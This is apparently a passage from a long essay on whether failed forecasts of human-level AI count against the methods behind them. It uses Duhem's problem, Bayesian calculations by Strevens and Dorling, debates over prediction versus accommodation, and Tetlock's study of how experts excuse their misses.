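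Moravec was wrong about the specific method. In his reply to Sandberg, he said that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed "much superior" to neural networks for robots. He also expected the money and the hard problems to come from a mass market in robots, but the largest advances of the 2020s came from text. He assumed nobody would pay for a giant computer to do what a person can do. David Villa, another commentator, had objected that a twenty-million-dollar machine might be worth buying just to prove that human-level AI was possible, or because a slightly larger one might surpass human level. AI companies now spend far more than that on computers.

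The claim that computing power is sufficient for success has held up worst. Home computers have roughly the power that Moravec thought would match overall human behaviour, but nobody has written a program that makes one do so. Training today's models also suggests that his figure left something out. At his figure of 100 million MIPS, a machine would need about 32,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, while a person takes about twenty years to grow up. Moravec allowed for larger computers during training, but even one a thousand times as powerful would need 32 years. Many recent models took much less than 10^26 operations, and the number keeps falling as methods improve, which can't be predicted from a count of MIPS.

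## How much should a failed forecast count against the method behind it?

A shortage of compute could plausibly explain the early misses, but that doesn't show the forecasters' methods were sound. Someone who knows only that a forecast missed can't tell whether the method was wrong or computers improved more slowly than the forecaster assumed.

Philosophers call this Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem argued that physicists can never test a hypothesis by itself, because they need other theories to derive a prediction from it and to interpret their instruments. One of his examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, the theory implies that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more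 slowly. François Arago, who had proposed the comparison, seems to have thought that such a result would refute the projectile theory for good. Duhem thought it showed only that the theory and the assumptions used with it couldn't all be true, and that physicists who cared enough about the theory could have kept it by changing some other assumption.

Pierre Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't dissect a patient to make a diagnosis and has to guess the cause from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine every wheel. AI forecasters are partly in the watchmaker's position, because they can look up how fast computers were in a given year without deciding whether anyone's forecasting method was any good. But if the method is a claim about what will happen once computers are fast enough, they can't test it directly until then.

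### Dividing the blame

Suppose a forecaster claims in 2000 that a machine will pass an agreed test of general ability within five years after a sufficiently powerful computer becomes affordable. This conditional claim is her method. Her auxiliary assumption is that such a computer will be affordable by 2015. Together, the claim and the assumption imply that a machine will pass the test by 2020, but none does.

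Before the miss, a reader gave the method a probability of 0.5 and the assumption a probability of 0.6. The reader also treated them as independent, which means that learning whether one was true would not have changed the probability of the other. We can picture the reader's opinion as 100 equally likely possibilities:

| | Computer affordable by 2015 | Computer late |
|---|---|---|
| Method sound | 30 | 20 |
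| Method unsound | 30 | 20 |

The miss rules out the 30 possibilities in which the method was sound and the computer was on time. The method is sound in 20 of the remaining 70, so the probability that it is sound falls from 0.50 to about 0.29. The computer was on time in 30 of the 70, so the probability of that assumption falls from 0.60 to about 0.43.

The philosopher Michael Strevens published a general formula for this calculation in 2001, and Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses it to study how people hold on to beliefs. Write *h* for the method, *a* for the assumption, and P(a|h) for the probability of the assumption if the method is sound. The formula takes three steps:

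1. The probability that the method is sound and the assumption false is P(h)(1 − P(a|h)).
2. The probability that they are not both true is 1 − P(a|h)P(h).
3. The miss shows that they are not both true, so the method's new probability, Q(h), is the first quantity divided by the second.

Q(h) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h))

With the reader's numbers, this is 0.5 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.3), or 0.2 / 0.7, which is the same 0.29.

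The formula is easier to understand in the odds form of Bayes' rule. A sound method misses only if the assumption is false, which had a probability of 0.4, and the formula treats an unsound method as certain to miss. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.4 divided by 1, which lowers the odds that the method is sound from 1 to 0.4. When the method and the assumption are independent, the likelihood ratio of a miss is the probability that the assumption is false.

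The penalty therefore depends heavily on how likely the assumption seemed beforehand. If the reader had thought the computer only 20% likely to arrive on time, the miss would have lowered their confidence in the method from 0.50 to 0.44. If they had thought it 95% likely, their confidence would have fallen to 0.05. A forecaster who was almost certain about hardware can still blame hardware when her forecast misses, but she can't also say that everyone should have expected the miss.

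### What an excuse can restore

The forecaster now publishes an essay that blames the failed forecast on slow progress in hardware. If her method was sound, the computer must have been late, since otherwise the machine would have passed the test. Suppose that in this case she would have found and described the delay with probability 0.9, and that if her method was unsound, she would still have found an equally plausible story about hardware with probability 0.7. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.3, so the essay raises the probability that her method was sound from 0.29 to about 0.34.

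The essay is worth so little because she would probably have written it anyway. In the 50 possibilities with an unsound method, the computer is late in 20 and on time in 30. If she blames hardware 90% of the time when it really is late, then a total of 0.7 requires her to blame it about 57% of the time when it isn't:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7

Suppose instead that she never blames hardware that arrived on time. The probability of the essay given an unsound method drops to 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. The likelihood ratio rises to 2.5, which brings the odds back to 1 and the probability that the method is sound back to 0.50. No essay about hardware can raise that probability further, because a reader can learn from it at most that the computer was late.

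Independent evidence also shows, more directly, that an explanation can cancel the penalty for a miss but by itself doesn't support the method. Suppose a reader looks up computer prices and finds that no powerful enough computer was affordable until 2021. This rules out every possibility in the first column of the table. The remaining 40 divide equally between sound and unsound methods, so the probability that the method is sound returns to 0.50, its value before the miss. It goes no higher because a late computer would have led to a miss whether or not the method was sound.

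Even full cancellation requires the miss to have been equally likely under both kinds of method once the computer was late. This fails if the excuse is true but too small. Suppose the computer was only a year late, and that a sound method makes the machine equally likely to arrive at any time in the five years that follow. A sound method would then have met the 2020 deadline four times in five. The method's probability after the miss is

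0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

The computer was late, but the delay was too short to explain much of the failure. Moravec's explanation of the early AI failures doesn't have this weakness, because the shortfall he described was enormous.

The calculation also depends on the method and the assumption being independent, but people who choose poor methods may also be worse at predicting hardware. If the assumption would fail 40% of the time with a sound method and 60% of the time with an unsound one, proof that the computer was late brings the probability that the method is sound back only to 0.40. A forecaster who blames late hardware admits that she misjudged it, which may lead a reader to doubt her other judgments.

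Two episodes that Gershman describes show the importance of independent evidence. In the 1840s, irregularities in the orbit of Uranus seemed to contradict Newton's theory of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each calculated that the pull of an unseen planet could account for them, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the orbit without it. Before astronomers searched for the two planets, the case for Vulcan resembled the case for Neptune.

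Finding Neptune removed the penalty against Newton's theory and also counted in its favor. Astronomers had used the theory to find the planet, which would have been a remarkable coincidence if the theory were badly wrong. Our forecaster needs a similar success to raise the probability that the method is sound above 0.50. Suppose the computer becomes affordable in 2021 and a machine passes the test by 2026. If this was certain to happen given a sound method and had a one in three chance given an unsound one, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the probability that the method is sound rises to 0.75.

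| What the reader has learned | Odds on the method | Probability of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 0.50 |
| The forecast missed | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| The forecaster has a plausible story | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Price records prove that the computer was late | 1 | 0.50 |
| The machine arrives once the computer does | 3 | 0.75 |

Even if she had never explained the miss, the success would have tripled the odds that the method is right, raising the probability from 0.29 to about 0.55. If 2026 passes without the machine, the method is false, because she can no longer blame the absence of the computer.

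The same arithmetic applies to any new date she offers. In 2000 the reader thought there was a 30% chance that the method and the assumption were both right. Suppose that after a complete excuse she publishes a new forecast, using the same method and a new assumption that also has a probability of 0.6. The chance that both are right is 0.5 × 0.6, which is 30% again. If the computer is already on sale, she no longer needs an assumption about when it will arrive, and the chance rises to 50%. A forecaster who says "we know why the old forecasts failed, and the cause has gone away" may therefore have an advantage over her predecessors. She has it because the cause has gone away, and would have it even if nobody had made the old forecasts.

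### When the rival theories did no better

So far the reader has compared the method with only one alternative, that it is unsound, and has assumed that an unsound method would miss. Astronomers who tested Newton's theory against the moon's motion were in a different position, and the philosopher Jon Dorling worked out what they should have concluded.

Over the centuries the moon appears to speed up slightly. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers counted the result as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. Yet astronomers treated the mismatch as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and other influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

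Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argued that it was rational to count the same data strongly for Newton's theory and then hardly at all against it, though this looks like favouritism. He gave the theory a starting probability of 0.9, and gave 0.6 to the assumption used with it to make the prediction. After the prediction failed, the theory's probability fell to 0.897 and the assumption's to 0.003.

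Most of the theory's serious rivals did not predict the acceleration either, and those that did usually made it far too large. Dorling estimated that only about a fiftieth of the probability that astronomers gave to rival theories belonged to ones that would have produced roughly the right effect without help from tidal friction. If *r* is that fraction, his formula is

new odds on theory = old odds on theory / (1 + r × old odds on assumption)

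The odds start at 9 to 1 on the theory and 1.5 to 1 on the assumption. The odds on the theory fall only to 9 / (1 + 0.03), or about 8.7 to 1. To keep the assumption, an astronomer had to accept one of the few rival theories that fitted. Their combined probability was 0.002, a fiftieth of the 0.1 probability that the theory was false. The odds on the assumption therefore fall to 1.5 × 0.002, or 0.003 to 1.

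Dorling found that the theory's higher initial probability did much less to protect it than he had originally suspected. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the assumption falls to 0.067. If they start at 0.9 and 0.99, the assumption still falls further, to about 0.165, but the theory also drops to 0.75. The precision of the prediction did not affect how far either probability fell, because it multiplied the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

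Dorling contrasted this with the social sciences, where he thought people could usually find a plausible rival theory that predicted the result the failed theory got wrong. His main example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards under capitalism would decline over the long run, when in fact they rose. Marx's defenders could blame an auxiliary assumption, for example about how little power workers had to improve their conditions. But most rival theories had led people to expect rising living standards, so the failure counted heavily against Marx's theory. It counted even more heavily because Marx had needed to be nearly certain of the assumption in order to predict a revolution.

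If all the rivals predicted the failure, *r* is 1. With Dorling's starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the odds on the theory then fall from 9 to 9 / 2.5, or 3.6, which is a probability of about 0.78. The assumption falls to 0.13. Strevens's formula also gives 0.78, since it treats the failure as certain whenever the theory is false. The table shows how the penalty changes with *r* when the assumption starts at 0.6:

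| Share of rivals' probability that predicted the failure (*r*) | Method that starts at 0.50 | Method that starts at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.29 | 0.78 |

A fall from 0.90 to 0.78 more than doubles the chance that the theory is false, from 10% to 22%. It cuts the odds that the theory is true by 60%, the same percentage as for the method that starts at 0.50. The fall may look small because, as Dorling warned, the usual scale of probabilities misleads people near its ends.

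### Does AI forecasting resemble astronomy or Marx?

The early AI forecasts look much more like Marx's prediction than like predictions of the moon's motion. Anyone who thought that AI forecasters were unreliable, or that enthusiasts underestimated how hard the problem was, expected the optimistic forecasts to miss. Shannon and Pierce doubted the optimists at the time, and most of the computer scientists in the 1972 survey expected to wait more than twenty years for human-level AI. It had not arrived by 1992, as they expected, which is evidence for their view over the optimists'.

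A failed forecast can count in favour of the sceptics' view that these forecasters are unreliable, even though that view gives no date for human-level AI and requires no theory of intelligence. The view needs only to have made the failure probable. But because it is so vague, the sceptics gain little credit when events turn out as they loosely expected, whereas a forecaster who gets a surprising date right gains a lot.

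A critic has to choose between two charges, though. One is that forecasters are too optimistic. In that case, AI that reaches some level earlier than they forecast surprises the critic too, and the case becomes more like astronomy. The other charge is just that their dates are no better than guesses. This is harder to refute, because misses in both directions support it, but it gives no reason to expect AI to arrive later than today's forecasters think.

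The early misses also count most directly against the methods that produced them. Moravec's method implied that computers in 1980 were much too slow for human-level AI, so both he and a sceptic would have expected Simon's forecasts to fail. The likelihood ratio of those failures between Moravec's method and the sceptic's view is therefore close to 1. He didn't need to excuse the failures to defend his method, but they gave it no advantage over the sceptic's view. Whether they are evidence about AI forecasters as a group and how much a long run of misses matters are separate questions.

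A failed forecast can also support the method behind it, if the outcome comes late or in a slightly different form. Dorling gives the example of the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two, and nobody could explain why. Physicists still accepted the experiment as strong support for the idea, because without such currents they had almost no reason to expect an effect close to that size. They later explained the discrepancy with relativistic quantum mechanics. Dorling adds that if Marx had predicted an unlikely revolution and got only its date wrong, the result would still have favoured his theory.

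Simon defended his chess forecast in the same way, saying he had the right outcome and the wrong date. The computer's eventual win should count against anyone who thought it impossible. But it is much weaker evidence for Simon's theory of thinking because, unlike Einstein's prediction, Simon's had a rival that did at least as well. Others had also predicted a win, but from faster computers, and they were right about how the machine would do it.

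### Where do the probabilities come from?

All of these results depend on starting probabilities that someone had to choose. Strevens thought that Dorling's kind of solution begged the question, because a person who doubts that evidence can divide the blame between a theory and its assumptions has no reason to accept probabilities that already assume that division. He wanted a more general answer, and his formula uses only the probability of the method and the probability of the assumption given the method, without an estimate of how well each rival would have predicted the failure.

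The philosophers Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that this simplicity required a much stronger condition than it appeared to. Strevens's formula gives the full effect of a miss only if a sound method with a false assumption is exactly as likely to miss as an unsound method. This condition can easily fail in the forecaster's example. If an unsound method has a 20% chance of getting the date right by luck, the miss lowers the probability that her method is sound to 0.33 instead of 0.29. If a sound method would have met the deadline half the time even with a late computer, the miss lowers that probability to 0.17.

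Strevens answered that his critics had mischaracterised his assumptions. His formula correctly gives the effect of learning only that the method and the assumption are not both true. A reader who knows more has to account for it separately. Gershman calls cases in which the data have any further effect "probably rare", but they must be common in AI forecasting, because we usually know how late the hardware was, how far short the machines fell, and what other people had predicted. Since rivals' predictions make such a large difference, Dorling's formula is more useful here, despite its extra inputs. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a paper that compares the two models, also favours Dorling's.

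In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo rejects the whole approach. She argues that Dorling's calculation amounts to a "homework problem" in which a philosopher knows what scientists concluded and looks for probabilities that lead to the same conclusion. Swapping the probabilities given to the theory and the assumption shifts the blame to the theory, and the formula can't determine which set is right. The philosopher John Earman, whom she quotes, finds such calculations illuminating but calls them only a "highly qualified success" for Bayesian methods.

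Dorling's partial answer is that his conclusion holds under large changes in the numbers. He thought astronomers' confidence in the assumption ranged from a little under a half to about 0.99, and the assumption takes most of the blame throughout that range. But this result depends on his estimate that only a fiftieth of the rivals' probability belonged to theories that fitted the data. He could defend that estimate by going through the rival theories of the time. AI forecasting has no comparable list, and an optimist and a sceptic could easily choose values of *r* that lead to opposite conclusions. Hartmann (2024) defends the Bayesian approach in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, but he rests his case on other applications. He doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Imre Lakatos, the philosopher best known for studying how scientists protect their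 central theories from failed predictions.

The main result about excuses doesn't depend on these choices. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, agrees with Mayo that subjective starting probabilities can't establish where the blame should go. He uses only likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the evidence under each combination of hypothesis and assumption. In his example, a patient tests positive for tuberculosis, but nobody knows which of two companies made the test. One company's test is positive for 997 in 1,000 people with the disease and 2 in 1,000 people without it. For the other company's test, the figures are 990 and 5. The result favours tuberculosis by a factor of about 500 or about 200, so it is strong evidence whichever company made the test.

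We can treat the forecaster's miss in the same way. If the computer was on time, a sound method could not have missed, so the miss shows the method was unsound. If the computer was late, a sound method and an unsound one would both have missed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the miss has no effect. Proof that the computer was late can therefore only remove the miss as evidence against the method. This holds whether the reader started with a probability of 0.5 or 0.9 that the method was sound, or had not assigned one. It still depends on the likelihoods, so if the delay was too short to explain the miss, the miss can still count against the method.

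Mayo proposes testing the auxiliary assumption separately, with a test that it would probably fail if it were false. She distinguishes between having evidence that an assumption is false and lacking evidence that it is true. Dorling's figure of 0.003 implies the former, but she thinks the moon's motion alone justified only the latter. The same distinction applies to the compute explanation. If nobody has shown that the computers of 1975 were fast enough, the early methods might have been sound, but the lack of proof is not evidence that the computers were too slow.

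She gives the example of the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers measured how much the sun's gravity bends starlight. One set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction, and scientists argued about whether to blame his theory or a distorted mirror. Arthur Eddington blamed the mirror. His known belief in Einstein's theory made opponents more suspicious, but his argument rested on a detailed analysis of the data that people could check whether or not they accepted the theory.

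Parts of the compute explanation can be checked in the same way. Even someone who thinks Moravec's forecasts are absurd can look up what a PDP-10 cost and how fast it ran. It is harder to establish how much computing power human-level AI requires, because Moravec's estimate is part of the disputed method. A critic who rejects that estimate can conclude from the PDP-10 figures only that researchers had slow computers, which McCarthy never denied.

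## Does an explanation found afterwards count for less than one stated beforehand?

By 1978 Moravec was blaming slow computers in print. The deadline for Simon and Newell's chess forecast had passed eleven years earlier, but the generation that Minsky allowed in 1967 still had years to run, and Good's latest date was about 1994. Moravec was therefore explaining one missed forecast after the event and giving a reason to expect two more misses. Most people would give him more credit for the reason he gave beforehand than for the explanation he gave afterwards, and philosophers have argued since the 1840s about whether they should.

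A theory accommodates a fact if someone built the theory to fit it, and predicts the fact if the theory fits without having been built around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute over whether prediction counts for more to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, while Mill thought such successes served to "impress the ignorant vulgar". The economist John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in 1921. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason strengthens the hypothesis, so a mere guess gains nothing from being made first.

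On this view, it doesn't matter whether a forecaster blames hardware the year before her deadline or the year after. The price records are the same in both years and support her explanation equally well.

The philosopher Colin Howson argued that a fact can support a theory built to fit it, which some philosophers have denied. In his example, someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn of black and white tickets, finds that 30% are black, and concludes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support her hypothesis very well, even though she built it entirely from them. Mayo gives the similar example of working out a class's average test score from the students' scores. In both examples the investigator has no choice about which answer to draw from the data, whereas two people who look at the same missed forecast can easily blame different things.

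Whether a theory came before or after the evidence can't matter in itself, because some of the best evidence for a theory is older than the theory. Astronomers had known about the irregularity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's theory explained it, but scientists still counted this as strong evidence for the theory. Choi explains in *Preregistration and Predictivism* that most philosophers now ask whether the theorist used the fact to construct the theory, and Einstein had not used Mercury's orbit. John Worrall, who did much to develop this approach, denies in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first.

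Judging evidence by whether the theorist used it to build the theory has its own problem, because the same evidence can then seem to support a theory or not depending on who proposes it. Suppose one scientist builds a theory from two sets of data, and another arrives at the same theory using only the first set. The second set would seem to support the theory only when the second scientist proposes it.

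The usual answer is that successful prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory more likely to be right. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) describes such views as widely accepted. Scientists are more divided. In a survey of 492 scientists reported in Schindler's *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, 55% of the natural scientists but only 36% of the social scientists thought that correctly predicting new phenomena was better evidence than explaining known ones.

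### What a correct guess reveals about the guesser

The philosopher Patrick Maher imagined someone flipping a coin 99 times. One person watches and writes down the results. Another wrote down predictions before the first flip, and all 99 turn out to be right. Both then say that the hundredth flip will be heads. Their lists are identical, but nearly everyone would trust the second person more. The chance of guessing all 99 flips correctly is about one in 630 billion billion billion, so she probably has some way of knowing how the coin will land.

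In a 2003 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Roger White compared a theorist's reliability to an archer's aim. If a theory fits a fact that the theorist did not design it to fit, its success is evidence that she chose it in a way that tends to lead to the truth. A fit she designed is not evidence of this, because a bad theorist could have achieved it too.

His argument applies to people who explain misses. Suppose a careful analyst identifies the main obstacle in advance 50% of the time and a careless one 10% of the time. Naming it in advance then raises the odds that an analyst is careful fivefold. Suppose also that after the miss, a careful analyst finds a plausible obstacle 95% of the time and a careless one 90%. Finding one then raises those odds by less than 6%.

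This assumes that we also hear about the wrong guesses. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin flips, we should expect one of them to get all ten right. Choi points out that a research method can likewise look reliable if we see only the true theories it produced. A forecaster who says she warned about the obstacle should be able to show a dated warning, along with her other warnings from the same period.

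Scientists have tried to solve this problem with preregistration, which means filing a research plan before collecting data, but the results have been mixed. Researchers often depart from their plans, and one study found no evidence that preregistration stops them from presenting hypotheses they formed after seeing the results as ones they held beforehand. A stricter version, in which journals agree to publish a study before anyone knows its results, looks more promising because studies accepted this way report fewer positive findings.

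Dellsén adds an advantage of explanations found afterwards. A scientist who has committed to a prediction has a motive to manipulate the data, while one who builds a hypothesis around existing data does not. Forecasters have a milder version of this motive. Someone who has publicly forecast human-level AI by a certain year has a reason to decide that whatever AI exists that year is human-level.

### How four causes can explain any four misses

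Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that building a theory around known facts is a fault only when nothing guards against overfitting. An overfitted theory matches past data so closely that it also fits their chance features, and so it predicts badly.

Suppose a forecaster gave dates for four milestones, all of which arrived late. She blames four causes:

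| Milestone | Years late | Causes she blames |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | slow hardware |
| B | 10 | slow hardware, budget cuts |
| C | 5 | slow hardware, too little data |
| D | 9 | slow hardware, budget cuts, too little data, poor methods |

She can now work out that hardware caused four years of delay, budget cuts six and the lack of data one. Together these make eleven years, but D was only nine years late, so poor methods must have made it arrive two years sooner. Chemists who believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston faced a similar problem. When they learned that some substances gain weight as they burn, some of them proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

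The forecaster can easily avoid this embarrassing result by deciding that the budget cuts didn't affect D after all. Poor methods then add four years, and every delay is positive. If she publishes only this version, nobody will know about the first. Both versions fit all four misses perfectly, and with four adjustable delays they would have fitted any other four misses just as well. But if slow hardware and poor methods affect a fifth milestone, the first version implies a delay of two years and the second a delay of eight.

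A duller explanation is that she sets all her dates about seven years too early, and that milestones also vary for reasons nobody can forecast. This misses the four delays by three, three, two and two years. Hitchcock and Sober compare theories using a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how accurately a model will predict new data:

score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable quantities

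The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits. If the unpredictable variation has a standard deviation of three years, the dull explanation loses about 1.4 points for its imperfect fit and 1 for its single adjustable number, so it scores −2.4. The four causes lose nothing for fit and 4 for their adjustable numbers, so they score −4, which is worse. (Both scores omit a constant that the explanations share.) If the standard deviation is only one year, the dull explanation scores −14, far below the four causes, because the differences between the delays are then too large to be accidents.

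When we can see both explanations and count their adjustable parts, we can compare them without asking when each was stated. Hitchcock and Sober think the timing matters when we can't do this. We can't do it for most explanations of missed forecasts, because they appear in essays that don't list the versions the writer discarded.

Worrall describes a related weakness in evidence used to set an adjustable number. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. The bands support that wavelength only if there are other reasons to believe that light is a wave. Moravec's argument from chess has the same weakness, because he chose the figure for Kasparov's efficiency to make the result of the match agree with his estimate of the brain's computing power.

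### Neptune, Vulcan and repairs that predict something

People often call an explanation ad hoc if someone adopted it only to save a theory from a failed prediction. Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories must risk being wrong, objected to explanations that nobody could test independently of the failure they explained. Yet Duhem's problem means that scientists can't avoid adjusting their auxiliary assumptions. In Schindler's survey, only about a quarter of the scientists thought ad hoc hypotheses should never be used. Those who would allow them under some conditions often said the hypothesis should be testable or temporary.

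Lakatos proposed a way to tell good repairs to a theory from bad ones in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1969) and later work. He judged a series of theories instead of one theory at a time. Scientists in a research programme keep a "hard core" of central claims and protect it by changing auxiliary assumptions. The programme is theoretically progressive if each change also predicts some new and unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observation confirms some of those predictions. It is degenerating if the changes only accommodate past failures.

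Suppose a forecaster's core claim is that computing power limits AI. If her forecast fails, she could postpone the date by ten years and change nothing else. Or she could argue that the failed programs had too little computing power, and predict that fields with better computers will turn out to have advanced faster. Moravec used chess as a case of this kind, although he already knew about chess when he made the argument.

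Le Verrier twice repaired Newton's theory by proposing a new planet, first Neptune and then Vulcan. Both repairs were theoretically progressive, because astronomers could look for the planet and might not find it. They found Neptune within a degree of the position he had calculated but never found Vulcan, though Gershman notes that Le Verrier died convinced it existed.

Neither the motive nor the form of the two proposals would have shown which was true. White's argument would even have favoured Vulcan, because Le Verrier had already predicted Neptune correctly. The reported sightings of Vulcan were less independent than they looked, because they came from people who knew what they hoped to see. Other observers settled the matter by looking for both planets and finding only Neptune.

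Proposing Neptune was more reasonable than its frequent use as an example of ad hoc reasoning suggests. Schindler reports that there is no evidence astronomers ever considered the proposal ad hoc, even before they found the planet. A formula in Strevens's 2001 paper helps explain why. Under it, a failed prediction counts mostly against whichever of the claims behind it was less secure beforehand, so the same repair can be sensible for a well-supported theory but not for a weaker one.

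For example, suppose astronomers gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.95 and gave 0.6 to the assumption that no unknown planet was disturbing Uranus. If the two were independent, the failed prediction lowers the theory's probability only to 0.88 but lowers the assumption's to 0.07. An unknown planet is now very probable, although nobody has looked for one. By contrast, suppose a forecasting method has a probability of 0.3 and relies on an independent assumption with a probability of 0.9. After a miss, the method's probability falls to 0.04 and the assumption's only to 0.86. The forecaster can still keep her method by rejecting the assumption, but there is only a 14% chance that the assumption was false.

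Gershman accordingly uses "ad hoc" for explanations that were improbable beforehand but fit the failure well, and some of these are true. Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, extend this approach to conspiracy theories, and argue that even conspiracy theorists may be reasoning correctly when they change a minor belief to protect a central one. They think these believers go wrong by never settling on a stable set of well-confirmed beliefs. This is a sensible standard for a programme that lasts decades, but someone deciding whether to trust next year's forecast may have only one or two changes of this kind to judge by.

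### Five questions to ask about an explained miss

These arguments suggest five questions:

1. Is there evidence for the cause apart from the miss?
2. Did anyone name the cause before the miss?
3. Does the cause also account for the successes?
4. Does the explanation rule anything out?
5. Does it lead to a new forecast that rival explanations would not?

Independent evidence matters most, because without it the only support for the explanation is the failed forecast it is supposed to excuse. The compute explanation has such evidence, at least for how slow the early computers were. But a true cause can lack independent evidence for a long time. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed an undetected particle to account for energy that seemed to disappear in radioactive decay. Some philosophers cite this as an ad hoc rescue. Physicists detected the particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

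Naming the cause in advance matters because nobody can tailor an explanation to a miss that hasn't happened yet. Moravec did this for the forecasts that were still open in 1978. So did Shannon, who in 1963 pointed to ignorance of how to connect the circuits. Their explanations differ, so we can't use timing to choose between them. Judging by timing can also be unfair to a true explanation. Anyone who forecast in 2015 that Tokyo would host the Olympic Games in the summer of 2020 was wrong because of a pandemic that nobody could have named. The evidence for that explanation is so good that it hardly matters whether the original forecast mentioned it. A forecaster who lists thirty possible obstacles, on the other hand, would get too much credit, because she will probably have named whichever one turns up.

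A cause that was equally present when forecasts succeeded can't fully explain why others failed. Chess supports the compute explanation, since chess programmers had better computers and made faster progress. Samuel's checkers program fits it less well, because it played well on the same model of computer that ran a terrible chess program. But comparing successes with failures can mislead when a cause only makes failure more likely. If a drunk driver gets home safely nine times and crashes on the tenth, the nine safe trips don't show that drinking played no part in the crash.

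An explanation that would fit any outcome gains no support from fitting the actual one. "AI turned out to be harder than expected" is compatible with a delay of two years or two hundred, whereas Moravec's explanation rules out a human-level program on a 1 MIPS computer. But it is easy to misjudge what an explanation rules out. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz reconciled the ether with this result by proposing that objects shrink slightly in the direction they move. Popper dismissed the proposal as a device for restoring agreement with the experiment. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum later pointed out that the proposal had other consequences, which physicists tested.

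A new forecast is most useful when rival explanations lead people to expect something else. If compute was the main obstacle, AI should have advanced faster once computers improved. McCarthy, who thought the computers were already good enough, had no such reason to expect faster progress. Progress did speed up, but Moravec had already seen several years of this by 1998, so only what came later was a new success for his paper. Even a correct new forecast doesn't show that all the assumptions behind it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument that Adams and Le Verrier predicted Neptune using assumptions that later proved entirely false. An AI forecaster could likewise get the next date right partly by luck, despite some false assumptions.

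## How readily do people explain away their misses, and who believes them?

A plausible excuse is weak evidence for a method if people with unsound methods can usually find one too. In the earlier example, a forecaster with an unsound method had a 70% chance of finding a good story about hardware, but that number was only an illustration. Psychologists have studied how often people make such excuses and how much they change their minds afterwards, and accounting researchers have studied whether audiences accept the excuses.

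### What political experts said when they were wrong

In the 1980s, American political advisers on the left and the right made wrong predictions about the Soviet Union and then found reasons to keep their views. In the talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2007) recalled liberals who had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives who had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. He called this way of keeping their views an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that people drew the same lesson whatever happened.

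Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 experts and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book by Collins, describes the basic task, in which experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts averaged twelve years of experience in their fields but barely did better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance.

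In a 1998 paper and again in the book, Tetlock recorded how experts defended forecasts that had missed. He found seven defences:

1. The conditions attached to the forecast never held.
2. A shock from outside intervened.
3. The predicted outcome almost happened.
4. The forecast was wrong only on timing.
5. Politics is too unpredictable for one forecast to prove anything.
6. It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite mistake would have been worse.
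7. Something improbable happened, as it sometimes does.

Any of these defences can be true. Someone who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada could fairly point out that the 1995 referendum failed by about one percentage point. Simon used the fourth defence when he said he had the right outcome for chess but the wrong date. The explanation that early forecasts needed computing power that did not yet exist is a version of the first.

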